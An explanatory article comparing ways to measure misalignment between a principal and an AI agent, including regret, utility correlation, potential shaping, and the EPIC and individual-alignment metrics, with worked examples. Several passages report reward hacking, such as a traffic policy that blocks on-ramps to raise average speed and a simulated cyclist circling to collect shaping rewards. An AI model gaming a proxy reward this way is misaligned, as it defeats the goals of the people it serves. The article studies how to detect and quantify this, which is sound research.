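# Measuring misalignment by chosen policies or by utility functions

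## Two ways to measure misalignment, and a case where they disagree

In economics and in research on artificial intelligence (AI), misalignment is a mismatch between the aims of a principal, whose interests count, and an agent, who acts on the principal's behalf. Examples of principals and agents include shareholders and managers, home sellers and estate agents, and travellers and the software that books their flights. Most practical questions about misalignment are about degree. An owner wants to know how far a manager's interests diverge from the firm's, and a buyer of automated assistants wants to know which of two products is better aligned with its users. Researchers have built two kinds of measure to answer such questions. Some compare what the two parties want, while others work out what the agent would choose and how much worse off the principal would be as a result.

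The classic account in economics is Jensen and Meckling's *Theory of the Firm* (1976), which defines an agency relationship as a contract under which one or more people (the principal) engage another (the agent) to perform a service for them and delegate some decisions. If both sides maximise their own utility, the agent probably won't always act in the principal's interests. The principal can pay for monitoring, and the agent can pay for guarantees of good conduct ("bonding"), but some divergence usually remains. Jensen and Meckling call the dollar value of the principal's welfare loss from this remaining divergence the "residual loss".

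*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) applies the terms "principal" and "agent" to AI. The principal is the user, designer or company that a system serves, and the agent is the system, which pursues whatever objective its designers managed to write down. In the paper's example, the designers of a content recommendation service care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and the community's well-being. Because revenue is easy to measure and well-being is extremely hard to measure, they write down only revenue and engagement quality. As the system optimises that objective, overall utility rises for a while, levels off and then drops.

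### Utilities, policies and values

Both kinds of measure start from a utility function, which assigns a number to every possible outcome so that the party prefers whatever has the higher expected number. The expected number, or expected utility, is the average over the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. An even gamble between an outcome worth 0.2 and one worth 0.8 has an expected utility of 0.5. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), the prevailing theory of instrumental rationality is that a decision-maker ought to maximize expected utility, though this theory has rivals. U_H is the principal's utility function (the H is for "human", the usual principal in AI research) and U_A is the agent's.

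A policy π specifies what to do in every situation that may come up. In a one-off decision, it is the option the agent takes. The value of a policy is its expected utility, which is J_H(π) under the principal's utility function and J_A(π) under the agent's. Each party's chosen policy is the one that is best by its own utility function, π_H for the principal and π_A for the agent. Calling these policies "chosen" idealises a little, because it assumes that each party can find its best policy and carry it out.

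### The utility gap and regret

A utility gap is any distance between U_H and U_A that one can compute without finding a policy, and so without considering what anybody would do. It compares the numbers that the two functions assign to each outcome. One could average the absolute differences, or calculate the correlation coefficient, which runs from +1, when the two sets of numbers rise and fall in exact proportion, to −1, when one falls exactly as the other rises. Correlation has the advantage of ignoring the arbitrary unit and zero point of a utility scale.

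Regret begins with the agent's choice and values it by the principal's standard:

regret = J_H(π_H) − J_H(π_A)

The left-hand term is the best result the principal could have had, and the right-hand term is the result it gets. Regret is never negative, because no policy scores higher than π_H on the principal's own utilities. The agent's utilities affect regret only through the policy they lead it to pick. The same subtraction works for any policy that somebody follows, whether or not it is the agent's best.

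Residual loss is an early relative of this quantity, although Jensen and Meckling measured it in dollars and counted only the loss that remained after monitoring and bonding. Language model researchers use the formula today. *Best-of-Tails* (2026) treats a policy as a probability distribution over possible responses to a prompt. It defines regret as the expected true reward of the best such policy minus that of the policy an alignment method produces.

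A regret of 5 means little by itself. If the principal's possible results run from 95 to 100, a loss of 5 is the worst that could have happened; if they run from −900 to 100, it is half of one per cent of the range. Normalised regret therefore divides by the distance between the principal's best and worst attainable values:

normalised regret = [J_H(π_H) − J_H(π_A)] / [J_H(π_H) − min J_H(π)]

where the minimum is over all policies. The result runs from 0, no loss, to 1, total loss. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, a study of how to compare reward functions, scale regret by the same range. Two awkward cases need a convention. When the principal is indifferent among all policies, the range is zero and the fraction has no meaning, so Skalse and colleagues multiply by the range on the other side of an inequality instead of dividing by it. And when the agent has several equally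 good best policies, regret is undetermined until one says how the agent breaks the tie.

### A choice among 101 outcomes

Suppose that a principal can have either of two agents, X or Y, pick one of 101 outcomes, numbered k = 0 to 100. The principal's utility for outcome k is U_H(k) = k/100. Agent X has the same utilities as the principal, except that it assigns 1.01 to outcome 0. Agent Y agrees with the principal that outcome 100 is worth 1 but reverses the order of the other outcomes, so that Y(k) = (99 − k)/100 for k from 0 to 99.

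| Outcome k | Principal | Agent X | Agent Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00 | 1.01 | 0.99 |
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.98 |
| 50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| 99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.00 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The correlations give every outcome equal weight. In hundredths, the principal's utilities are the whole numbers from 0 to 100, with a mean of 50 and a variance of (101² − 1)/12 = 850. X's utilities are the whole numbers from 1 to 101, with a mean of 51 and the same variance. Outcome 0 adds nothing to the sum of products, because the principal's utility there is zero, so the average product is (1² + 2² + … + 100²)/101 = 338,350/101 = 3,350. The covariance is 3,350 − 50 × 51 = 800, and the correlation is 800/850 = 16/17, or about +0.94.

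Y's utilities are the whole numbers from 0 to 100 in another order, so their mean is again 50 and their variance 850. Outcomes 0 to 99 contribute 161,700 to the sum of products and outcome 100 contributes 10,000, so the average product is 171,700/101 = 1,700. The covariance is therefore 1,700 − 50 × 50 = −800, and the correlation is −800/850 = −16/17, or about −0.94.

X also looks much better aligned than Y on other measures of the utility gap. The average absolute difference from the principal's utilities is 0.01 for X and about 0.50 for Y. Of the 5,050 pairs of outcomes, X ranks 4,950 in the same order as the principal, while Y ranks only 100 that way.

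X assigns utility 1.01 to outcome 0 and 1.00 to outcome 100, so it picks outcome 0. The principal gets utility 0 when it could have had 1, so regret is 1. Normalised regret is also 1, its maximum. Y assigns 1.00 to outcome 100 and 0.99 to outcome 0, so it picks outcome 100, and the principal's regret is zero.

The two measures disagree because correlation weights all outcomes equally, while X's choice depends only on which outcome has the highest utility for X. If X's utility for outcome 0 drops from 1.01 to 0.99, X will pick outcome 100 instead. Regret then falls from 1 to 0, but the correlation only rises from 0.941 to 0.943. Giving outcome 0 more weight because X will pick it would require working out X's choice first, so the measure would no longer compare utility functions alone.

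Regret, unlike correlation, depends on which party chooses for the other. The principal would be a nearly perfect agent for X, even though X is a disastrous agent for the principal. If the principal chose on X's behalf, it would pick outcome 100, which is worth 1.00 to X. X's best outcome is worth 1.01 and its worst, outcome 1, is worth 0.01, so X's normalised regret would be only 0.01.

Y's preferences are familiar, although Y may look the more contrived of the two. A builder has similar preferences if the client pays only for a finished house and the builder would otherwise rather do less work. At every stage before completion, the builder's preferences are the opposite of the client's, but the builder still finishes the house.

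### Decisions that unfold in steps

For X and Y, a policy is a single choice. But many AI systems act repeatedly, and each action changes what they can do next. The usual model of such tasks is the Markov decision process, which has a set of states, a set of actions, and transition probabilities that give the chance of each next state after a given action in a given state. These probabilities depend only on the present state and action, so the state must include everything about the past that affects what happens next. A reward function, the step-by-step form of a utility function, assigns a number to each step. A discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, makes a reward count for less the later it arrives. A policy then gives the probability of each action in each state, and its value J(π) is the expected discounted total r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + … from the starting state. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 at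 every step gives a value of 10.

The textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* describes a robot that collects empty drink cans in an office. Its battery is either high or low. It can search for cans, wait for someone to bring one or, when the battery is low, go back to recharge. Each can earns a reward of 1. If the battery dies during a search, someone must rescue and recharge the robot, and the reward is −3. The chapter leaves the other quantities as symbols. Suppose that a completed search yields 2 cans on average and a wait yields 1, that half of the searches started on a high battery leave it low, that half of those started on a low battery end in a rescue, and that the discount factor γ is 0.9.

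With those numbers, the principal's best policy is to search on a high battery and recharge on a low one. Its value from a high battery, v, satisfies v = 2 + 0.9(½v + ½ × 0.9v), which gives about 13.8. Waiting forever is worth 10. Now take an agent whose reward function differs from the principal's in one entry: a rescue counts as 0 instead of −3. This agent's best policy is to search all the time, which it values at 15.5. Constant searching is worth 8.75 to the principal, so regret is about 5. No other policy starting from a high battery is worse for the principal, so normalised regret is 1. Changing one entry has the same effect here as changing one outcome had for Agent X.

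Cases like this also occur in tasks that were not designed to show them. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) studies proxy rewards, which stand in for a true objective that designers cannot specify. One of its tasks is a traffic simulator in which a few autonomous cars help to regulate the flow of human drivers. The true reward is the negative of all vehicles' total commuting time, and the proxy is average speed. In ordinary driving the two correlate clearly. A policy trained on average speed alone learned to block the motorway on-ramps, which sped up traffic on the motorway but completely stopped the cars on the ramps. Its true reward was about −57,400, compared with −2,280 for a policy based on a standard model of human driving and −930 for a policy trained on the true reward. If that last policy stands in for π_H, the regret of optimising the proxy is roughly 56,000,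 about forty times the regret of the human-driving policy.

Laidlaw and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations of pandemic control and insulin dosing, in a small grid world where a robot waters tomatoes, and in a language model trained against a reward model, which is a reward function learned from human judgements. In the language model experiment, a larger reward model served as the true reward, and the score under it fell from 16.4 to 9.2 as the language model optimised a smaller one. Their correlations cover only the states and actions that a baseline policy visits, whereas Agent X's correlation covers every outcome equally, including outcome 0. Another difference is that trained policies only approximate chosen ones. In the tomato world, the policy trained on the true reward scored 8.5, while one trained on the proxy, with a penalty for straying from the baseline, scored 9.2.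 The accuracy of a regret estimate therefore depends on how good a policy the search for π_H finds.

### Three positions

Researchers who want to put a number on misalignment have taken three positions on what to compare.

One way to measure misalignment is to compare utility functions. Sourbut, Hammond and Wood (2024), in *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games*, treat alignment as similarity of preferences and argue that the outcome of a game does not change how much those preferences differ. By this standard, X is close to perfectly aligned and Y is close to perfectly opposed.

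Another is to compare the value of chosen policies, as residual loss and regret do. The verdicts on X and Y then swap places.

The remaining position is to compare how each party ranks all policies, including those that neither would choose. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022) calls a true reward and its proxy "hackable" if they rank any pair of policies in opposite ways. The distances that Skalse and colleagues constructed are zero exactly when two reward functions rank all policies alike. Neither agent ranks all policies as the principal does. X would move from outcome 100 to outcome 0. Y would move from outcome 99 to outcome 0, which leaves the principal 0.99 worse off, even though Y's favourite outcome is harmless.

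An evaluator who has to choose one agent to approve, or one reward model to release, cannot act on all three verdicts. Measuring regret to settle the choice is difficult. Skalse and colleagues point out that training a policy on a learned reward function and then scoring it takes a lot of compute, and that a bad score may reflect poor training as much as a poor reward function. Some researchers do it anyway. *Discovering Implicit Large Language Model Alignment Objectives* (2026) tries to recover the objective behind a model's training. To grade the recovered objective, it trains a policy on it and compares the true reward that policy earns with what a policy trained on the true objective earns, expressed as a fraction. Measuring a utility gap usually takes far less compute, and on the 101 outcomes it would have led the evaluator to choose X.

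Which measure is more useful depends largely on what the evaluator has to decide. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) argues that research has focused more on improving alignment than on when it is sufficient for delegation, and that this depends on a system's accuracy and reach as well as its values. Someone deciding whether to delegate a particular task has good reason to consider the expected loss on it. But that loss may mislead someone trying to repair a system, because it can have causes other than conflicting aims. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes an AI agent that acts on a vendor's web page which its user would have rejected. The user bears a residual loss although no interests diverge, and rewriting the agent's objective would not remove it.

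## Changes to a utility function that leave choices unchanged

Researchers who compare utility functions, chosen policies or whole rankings all agree that a measure of misalignment should ignore any difference between two utility functions that never affects a preference. Such differences can be very large. In a one-off decision, the only ones are in the unit and the zero point of the utility scale. Tasks with many steps allow several other kinds of difference that leave preferences unchanged.

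### Units and zero points

One can recover a utility function from preferences over lotteries, which are gambles with known probabilities. Suppose a principal assigns 1 to its best outcome and 0 to its worst. If it likes a third outcome exactly as much as a gamble with a 0.3 chance of the best outcome and a 0.7 chance of the worst, the third outcome has utility 0.3. If the principal had assigned 107 and 7 instead of 1 and 0, the third outcome would have utility 0.3 × 107 + 0.7 × 7 = 37, which is 100 × 0.3 + 7. Once the principal has picked numbers for two outcomes, its preferences determine the utilities of all the others.

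Replacing a utility function U with aU + b, where a is positive, is a positive affine transformation. It changes the expected utility E of every lottery to aE + b, so the lotteries stay in the same order. A negative a would reverse the order. Other transformations can keep the outcomes in order and still change the order of the lotteries. For example, a principal with utilities 0, 0.6 and 1 for three outcomes prefers the middle one to an even gamble between the other two, which has an expected utility of 0.5. Squaring the utilities keeps the outcomes in order but lowers the middle one to 0.36, while the gamble stays at 0.5, so the gamble is now preferred.

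Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, apply this theory to language models, treating a model as a lottery over responses for each prompt. They assume that preferences over models are complete (any two models are comparable), transitive, continuous (tiny changes in probability cause no jumps) and independent (mixing two options with the same third option does not change which is better). Two reward functions then rank all models alike exactly when

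r₁(x, y) = a·r₂(x, y) + b(x), with a > 0,

for every prompt x and response y. The constant b can vary from prompt to prompt, because a model has no say in which prompts it receives. The multiplier a has to be the same for all of them, because it determines how much a better answer to one prompt counts against a worse answer to another.

The raw distance between two utility functions depends on their units and zero points. On the 101 outcomes, where U_H(k) = k/100, the function 100·U_H + 7 differs from U_H by 56.5 on average, yet an agent with that function would make the same choices as the principal. Agent X's function differs from U_H by only 0.01, yet Agent X picks the principal's worst outcome. The functions 0.001·U_H and −0.001·U_H differ by only 0.001 on average, but they rank the outcomes in opposite orders. Skalse and colleagues object that the L₂ distance, the square root of the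 sum of squared differences, can likewise be large between functions that lead to the same choices and small between opposed ones.

### Regret and the principal's scale

Changing the agent's utility function in these ways doesn't affect regret, but changing the principal's can. If 100·U_A + 7 replaces U_A, the agent still picks the same policy and the principal values that policy as before, so regret stays the same. If 100·U_H + 7 replaces U_H, the 7 cancels in the subtraction, but regret is multiplied by 100. Agent X's regret rises from 1 to 100, although the principal wants the same things and gets the same outcome. Dividing regret by the principal's range solves this because the range also grows a hundredfold, so normalised regret stays at 1.

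The range has to cover the whole policy, however. In an example from Whitfill and Slocum, model A avoids a dangerous medical error on one prompt, an improvement worth 100, while model B gives slightly better answers to two other prompts, worth 0.2 each. If no other responses are possible, the best attainable total is 100.4 above the worst. Model A's normalised regret is 0.4/100.4, or about 0.004, and model B's is about 0.996. An evaluator who normalised each prompt separately and averaged the results would get 0.67 for A and 0.33 for B, and would wrongly release B. Separate normalisation gives each prompt its own multiplier, which the theorem does not allow.

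Comparisons that record only which response is better lose the same information. Whitfill and Slocum prove that no training method based on such comparisons alone can always find the most preferred model. Whitfill and Slocum also asked people how much they would pay for each improvement. In a test with models that differed on only three prompts, training on those amounts favoured, in 90% of cases, the model that people preferred overall, compared with 83% for training on the comparisons alone.

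### A metric for games that depends on the unit

A proposed measure can fail this test even when its designers had affine transformations in mind. The Stavrianos and Turner metric comes from a blog post, *Game-theoretic Alignment in terms of Attainable Utility* (2021), and applies to games between any number of players. It takes the highest total payoff that the players can reach together and subtracts the sum of the highest payoffs that each could reach individually:

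α = max Σ uᵢ − Σ max uᵢ

A score of α = 0 means that one outcome gives every player its maximum payoff, and lower scores mean more conflict. In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails; one wins if the coins match and the other wins if they don't. The winner gets +1 and the loser −1. The payoffs always total 0 and the players' maxima add up to 2, so α = 0 − 2 = −2. If all payoffs double, the total is still 0 but the maxima add up to 4, so α = −4. The players' preferences over lotteries are unchanged, but their measured misalignment has doubled.

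Adding a constant to a player's payoffs causes no problem, since both terms rise by the same amount. The post lists consistency with affine transformations among its requirements, but only in a weak form, in which the metric has to be an affine or piecewise affine function of the payoffs. Such a metric can still grow when the payoffs are scaled up. So can covariance, another candidate in the post. When both players choose at random, doubling the payoffs changes covariance from −1 to −4, while correlation stays at −1.

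One fix is to first rescale each player's payoffs to run from 0 to 1, which gives α = −1 for both versions of the game. But this assumes that every player's full range of payoffs matters equally, which is a substantial assumption whenever a measure adds up several people's utilities.

### Potential shaping

In a task with many steps, rewards at different times can cancel, so two reward functions can look very different and still lead to the same choices. Much of the theory comes from research on reward shaping, the practice of adding rewards to help a system learn faster. The slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016) describe a 1998 experiment in which this went wrong. A simulated cyclist received rewards for riding towards a goal but no penalty for riding away from it, and it learned to ride in circles around the starting point. Klassen's simplified version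 has a penalty of 1 per step, a prize of 100 at the goal and a bonus of 3 for each step in the right direction. A step forward then earns 2 and a step back loses 1, so a cyclist who goes back and forth for long enough will earn more than the prize.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, showed how to avoid this. The designer assigns a number Φ(s), called a potential, to each state s. A move from state s to state s′ then earns an extra

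γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

A cyclist who gains potential by approaching the goal loses it again by riding away.

Take a path from a start through a middle state to a final state, with γ = 0.9, a potential of 10 at the middle state and 0 at the other two. The first move earns an extra 0.9 × 10 − 0 = +9. The second earns 0.9 × 0 − 10 = −10. Because the second reward comes one step later, it counts for 0.9 × (−10) = −9 at the start, and the net effect is zero. On a longer path, the potential of each state along the way enters once on arrival and once on departure, and the two cancel in the same manner. Only the potential of the starting state s₀ remains:

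J′(π) = J(π) − Φ(s₀)

The agent's policy doesn't affect where the agent starts, so shaping shifts every policy's value by the same amount, much as b(x) shifts the value of every response to a prompt. The gaps between policies don't change. As the lecture notes *Reward Shaping* (2023) point out, a policy that is nearly optimal before shaping is therefore nearly optimal afterwards. Shaping the principal's reward function also leaves regret unchanged, even without normalisation.

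Correlation ignores units and zero points, but it doesn't ignore shaping. Consider again the can-collecting robot, with γ = 0.9, and give the low-battery state a potential of −10 and the high-battery state a potential of 0. Running the battery down now costs an extra 9, restoring it earns an extra 10, and each step that begins and ends on a low battery earns an extra 1. The average reward for each action changes as follows:

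| Battery and action | Original reward | Shaping | New reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| High, search | 2 | −4.5 | −2.5 |
| High, wait | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Low, search | −0.5 | +5.5 | 5 |
| Low, wait | 1 | +1 | 2 |
| Low, recharge | 0 | +10 | 10 |

If the five rows count equally, the correlation between the original and new rewards is about −0.84. By that standard, an agent with the new rewards is strongly misaligned with a principal who has the old ones. But starting from a high battery, searching and then recharging is still worth 13.8, waiting forever 10 and constant searching 8.75. For this reason, EPIC, a distance between reward functions, removes shaping before it calculates a correlation.

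### Constants in tasks that end

Adding a constant to every step's reward doesn't change which policy is best in a task that never ends. With γ = 0.9, an extra 1 per step adds 10 to the value of every policy. But the same change can alter the best choice when some options take longer than others. Suppose one option ends after a single step worth 1, and another ends after three steps worth 0.5 in total. Without discounting, the first is better. With an extra 1 per step, the first is worth 2 and the second 3.5. This is consistent with affine invariance, which requires any added constant to be the same for every outcome, because here the first outcome gains 1 and the second gains 3.

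The effect can reverse a task's objective. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) describes a task in which each step gives a reward of -1 until the agent reaches a goal. If the reward is +1 instead, every optimal policy avoids the goal. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) reports a similar effect in experiments with agents that learn a reward function from demonstrations. When the learned rewards were all positive, the agents in every environment failed to learn the task and kept going until the time limit. When they were all negative, some agents ended their episodes early without finishing the task.

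This problem particularly affects rewards learned from human judgements. According to *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023), adding a constant to the function that a system learns from people's comparisons leaves the fit to the data unchanged. The data therefore can't be used to determine the constant, even though its value can change whether ending the task is desirable. One solution is to treat each finished episode as continuing forever in its final state with a reward of 0, so that all options last equally long.

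Potential shaping needs a similar precaution. If the episode in the three-state example ended at the middle state, the agent would keep the +9 because no later step would offset it. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) traces the problem to the leftover term γⁿΦ(sₙ), which depends on the state sₙ where an episode of n steps ends. The standard fix is to set the potential of every terminal state to zero.

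### When two reward functions rank all policies alike

Moving reward between the possible results of an action also leaves choices unchanged if the action's average reward stays the same. A reward can depend on the state that an action happens to lead to, but a policy's value depends only on the average over those states. When the robot searches on a low battery, it has an even chance of getting a reward of 2 or of needing a rescue, at −3, so the average is −0.5. Changing the two rewards to 100 and −101, or making both −0.5, keeps the same average. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, call such a change S′-redistribution, after the usual symbol for the next state. The term also covers any change to the reward for a transition that never occurs.

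Two reward functions rank all policies in the same order if and only if they differ by potential shaping, positive scaling and S′-redistribution. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) first proved this, and *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) restates the theorem for a given discount factor and given transition probabilities.

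The "if" half follows from the calculations above. The "only if" half resembles the argument about lotteries. A policy's value is a sum of rewards weighted by the discounted frequency of each transition. If R₁ and R₂ rank all policies alike, the policy values must satisfy J₂ = aJ₁ + b for some positive a. Every policy then has value b under the reward function R₂ − aR₁, so under that function no action is better than any other in any state the agent can reach. If V(s) is the value of state s under R₂ − aR₁, each action's average reward must equal V(s) minus γ times the average value of the next state. Potential shaping with Φ = −V gives the same average rewards, so R₂ − aR₁ can differ from it only by redistribution.

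Ng and colleagues found that, without further assumptions about the environment, potential shaping is the only addition to a reward function that is guaranteed to leave optimal policies unchanged. S′-redistribution is compatible with that result because it relies on particular transition probabilities. If the chance of a rescue fell from 50% to 40%, searching with a low battery would be worth 0 on average under the original rewards and 19.6 under the redistributed rewards of 100 and −101.

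### Sharing only a best policy

Many more pairs of reward functions have the same best policies but rank the others differently. Skalse and Abate describe how to construct all of them. Their method assigns each state any number as its new best attainable value, then sets the rewards so that every action that used to be optimal achieves exactly that value and every other action falls short of it. The shortfalls can be any size and need not follow the old order.

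Agent Y and the principal share only their first choice, yet Agent Y has zero regret, as does any agent whose first choice matches the principal's. A measure based on chosen policies is therefore unaffected by far more than changes in units, zero points, shaping and redistribution. Similarly, if an expert always acts optimally, its demonstrations cannot distinguish two reward functions that have the same optimal policies, however many are observed.

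## The case for comparing utility functions directly

If an agent and its user agree only on the best policy, the agent does no harm while that policy is available. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) gives an example with three states. A user prefers A to B and B to C, while the agent prefers A to C and C to B. While the agent can reach A, it goes there and regret is zero. If A becomes unreachable after deployment, the agent goes to C, the state the user likes least. An evaluator who only watched the agent choose A would miss this problem, but could find it in advance by comparing the two rankings.

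### Problems with testing behaviour

Researchers usually evaluate a learned reward function by training a policy on it and looking at what the policy does, which Gleave and colleagues call the rollout method. The agent that prefers A to C and C to B would pass such a test in any environment where it can reach A. The method also takes a lot of compute, and a bad result may come from poor policy training rather than from the reward function. The survey *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Wan and colleagues, 2025) adds that chance events in the environment also affect the results.

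Training a policy can also be dangerous. Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos (2025), in *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity*, point to healthcare and autonomous vehicles, where a system that learns by trial and error could hurt people.

A more basic argument is that regret depends on circumstances unrelated to anyone's goals. In an environment that moves to a random state whatever the agent does, every policy has the same expected utility, so regret is zero even if the agent wants the exact opposite of what the principal does. Similarly, two voters who disagree about a tax still disagree just as much if the vote is cancelled. Sourbut and colleagues take the same view of players in a game.

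### Individual alignment

Sourbut and colleagues study delegation games, in which several principals each hand their decisions to an agent and the agents then interact. Their measure of individual alignment compares one agent with its own principal. The first step is to shift and scale each utility function U:

Û = (U − c) / m(U − c)

Here c is a central value of U, such as its mean, and m is a norm, which measures the overall size of a list of numbers. After this step, two utility functions are identical if and only if they express the same preferences over lotteries. The second step is to take the distance between them:

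individual alignment = 1 − ½ m(Û_H − Û_A)

Each rescaled function has size 1, so the distance between two of them is at most 2. The score therefore runs from 0, for opposite preferences, to 1, for identical ones.

Here c is the mean over the 101 outcomes and m is the Euclidean norm (the square root of the sum of squares), as in the experiments by Sourbut and colleagues. With their means subtracted, the principal's and Agent X's utilities both have a norm of 2.93. At outcome 0, the principal's utility is then −0.50 and X's is +0.50, a difference of 1. At each of the other 100 outcomes, the difference is only 0.01. The distance is therefore √(1² + 100 × 0.01²)/2.93 = 0.343, and X's individual alignment is 1 − 0.343/2, or about 0.83. The same calculation for Agent Y gives a distance of 1.97 and a score of about 0.015.

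With these choices, the score depends only on the correlation ρ between the two utility functions:

individual alignment = 1 − √((1 − ρ)/2)

Unrelated preferences, with a correlation of 0, score about 0.29, so a score of 0.5 already indicates some agreement.

The score depends on the norm. In an example from Sourbut and colleagues, two self-driving cars each choose between an autobahn and a beachfront road. The first car most wants the autobahn to itself, while its passenger most wants to be alone on the beachfront road. The second car and its passenger both want the autobahn to themselves. For simplicity, the example uses the maximum norm, which is the largest absolute value in the list. The scores are then 1/3 for the first car and 5/6 for the second. With the mean and the Euclidean norm, the same payoffs give 0.24 for the first car and 0.90 for the second.

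The maximum norm also has the defect that it can give completely opposite preferences and partly opposite ones the same distance. Suppose a principal's rescaled utilities for three outcomes are −1, 0 and 1. An agent with utilities 1, 0 and −1 has opposite preferences and is at distance 2 from the principal. An agent with 1, 1 and −1 is also at distance 2, although it is indifferent between the first two outcomes. Sourbut and colleagues avoid such ties by requiring a strictly convex norm, such as the Euclidean one, and by using the same norm in both steps.

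The evaluator also has to decide how much each outcome counts. Sourbut and colleagues give every outcome some weight. They considered counting only equilibria, the outcomes from which no player would gain by changing strategy alone, since self-interested players will not settle on anything else. They decided against it mainly because the equilibria depend on how competent the agents are, so an agent that became better at planning could appear to have changed its goals. Counting only equilibria would also ignore agreement and disagreement about outcomes that never happen.

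This measure needs little data. An evaluator who knows both parties' utilities for a sample of outcomes can estimate it without seeing anyone play. In simulated games with up to 10,000 outcomes, Sourbut and colleagues found alignment far easier to estimate than the agents' capabilities. When they held everything else fixed in small random games, the principals did better on average as individual alignment rose.

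### EPIC: removing shaping before comparing

EPIC, short for Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison, removes potential shaping by canonicalisation: it replaces each reward function with a standard representative of all those that differ from it only by shaping. For a step from state s to state s′ by action a, the new reward is

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γE[R(s′, A, S′)] − E[R(s, A, S′)] − γE[R(S, A, S′)]

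E is the average over random states S and S′ and a random action A. The evaluator chooses the distributions of states and actions, which need not match those in any particular environment.

The formula works because shaping lowers the average reward for leaving a state by that state's potential, apart from a constant. The second term therefore cancels the potential of s′, the third cancels the potential of s, and the last removes the remaining constant.

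In the earlier three-state example, the potentials were 0, 10 and 0, γ was 0.9 and shaping added 9 to the first move. Suppose that every reward was zero before shaping. If all three states are equally likely, the average reward is −7 for leaving the middle state, 3 for leaving the first state and −1/3 overall. The canonical reward is

9 + 0.9 × (−7) − 3 − 0.9 × (−1/3) = 9 − 6.3 − 3 + 0.3 = 0

which is what the step was worth before shaping.

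EPIC then calculates the correlation ρ between the two canonical reward functions. This calculation requires a coverage distribution, which gives the weight of each step. The EPIC distance is the Pearson distance:

D = √((1 − ρ)/2)

The EPIC distance is 0 for equivalent reward functions, about 0.71 for uncorrelated ones and 1 for opposite ones. For a single choice without shaping, it equals 1 minus the individual alignment score above, so Agent X is at distance 0.17 and Agent Y at 0.985. The can-collecting robot's original and shaped rewards had a correlation of about −0.84, but their EPIC distance is 0.

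### What EPIC implies about regret

Gleave and colleagues proved that a small enough EPIC distance guarantees a small regret. If R_H and R_A are the principal's and the agent's reward functions, then

J_H(π_H) − J_H(π_A) ≤ [16K‖R_H‖₂ / (1 − γ)] × D(R_H, R_A)

‖R_H‖₂ is the root-mean-square size of the principal's rewards. K measures how well the coverage distribution represents the steps that the two chosen policies take. K times the weight that distribution gives any step must be at least the probability that either policy takes that step at any given time. If the coverage distribution gives a common step very little weight, K is large and the guarantee is weak.

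If coverage is adequate, the bound holds for any transition probabilities, including those of untested environments, but it can be very loose. With uniform coverage, K can be as large as the number of states squared times the number of actions, which is 405 for nine states and five actions. If all rewards have the same size, regret cannot exceed 2‖R_H‖₂/(1 − γ), so the bound is informative only for distances below 1/(8K), or about 0.0003 in this case. No reward distance could provide a corresponding lower bound for every environment, because regret is always zero where actions make no difference.

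### Experiments with EPIC

Gleave and colleagues first tested EPIC on hand-written reward functions. In a nine-cell grid, two reward functions that looked very different but differed only by scaling and shaping had an EPIC distance of 0. Another pair, "Path" and "Cliff", had a distance of 0.27, even though they had the same best policy when every move succeeded and the rollout method could therefore have treated them as equivalent. If the agent sometimes slips, the best policy for Cliff takes a detour with a penalty of 1 to avoid the risk of a penalty of 4, so the two reward functions no longer lead to the same behaviour.

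In a second task, an agent accelerates left or right along a line to reach the centre. The EPIC distance between equivalent reward functions was less than 0.001. A distance based on the correlation between total rewards per episode was 0.56 for one such pair, because shaping affects the totals when episodes begin in different states. A third method, which searches for the closest equivalent reward function, gave 0.58 because the search was inaccurate. The search took 31 hours for all the comparisons, while EPIC took less than two hours, or 17 seconds at lower precision.

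The most informative test used a maze in which an agent has to go round a wall to reach a goal. Gleave and colleagues learned reward functions by several methods, measured their distances from the true reward, and then trained policies on them in this maze and in another with the wall in a different place. The table gives the EPIC distances under three coverage distributions and the true reward that the trained policies earned. Numbers closer to zero are better.

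| Reward function | Distance, random actions | Distance, expert actions | Distance, mixture | Return, first maze | Return, second maze |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | −5.2 | −6.6 |
| Learned from reward labels | 0.036 | 0.034 | 0.026 | −5.5 | −6.3 |
| Learned from comparisons | 0.069 | 0.100 | 0.057 | −5.6 | −5.0 |
| Learned from demonstrations (states) | 0.572 | 0.520 | 0.404 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
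| Learned from demonstrations (states and actions) | 0.776 | 0.930 | 0.894 | −30.7 | −29.0 |
| "Mirage" | 0.017 | 0.000 | 0.397 | −30.4 | −29.1 |

Among the four learned reward functions, small distances went with good returns in both mazes, and the ranking by distance was the same under all three coverage distributions. The two reward functions learned from demonstrations also show how testing behaviour can mislead. Their learning method trains a policy alongside the reward function, and those policies did well in the first maze, with returns of −5.4 and −5.1. An evaluator who watched only those policies would have approved both reward functions. But new policies trained on the same reward functions did very badly, as expected from their large distances.

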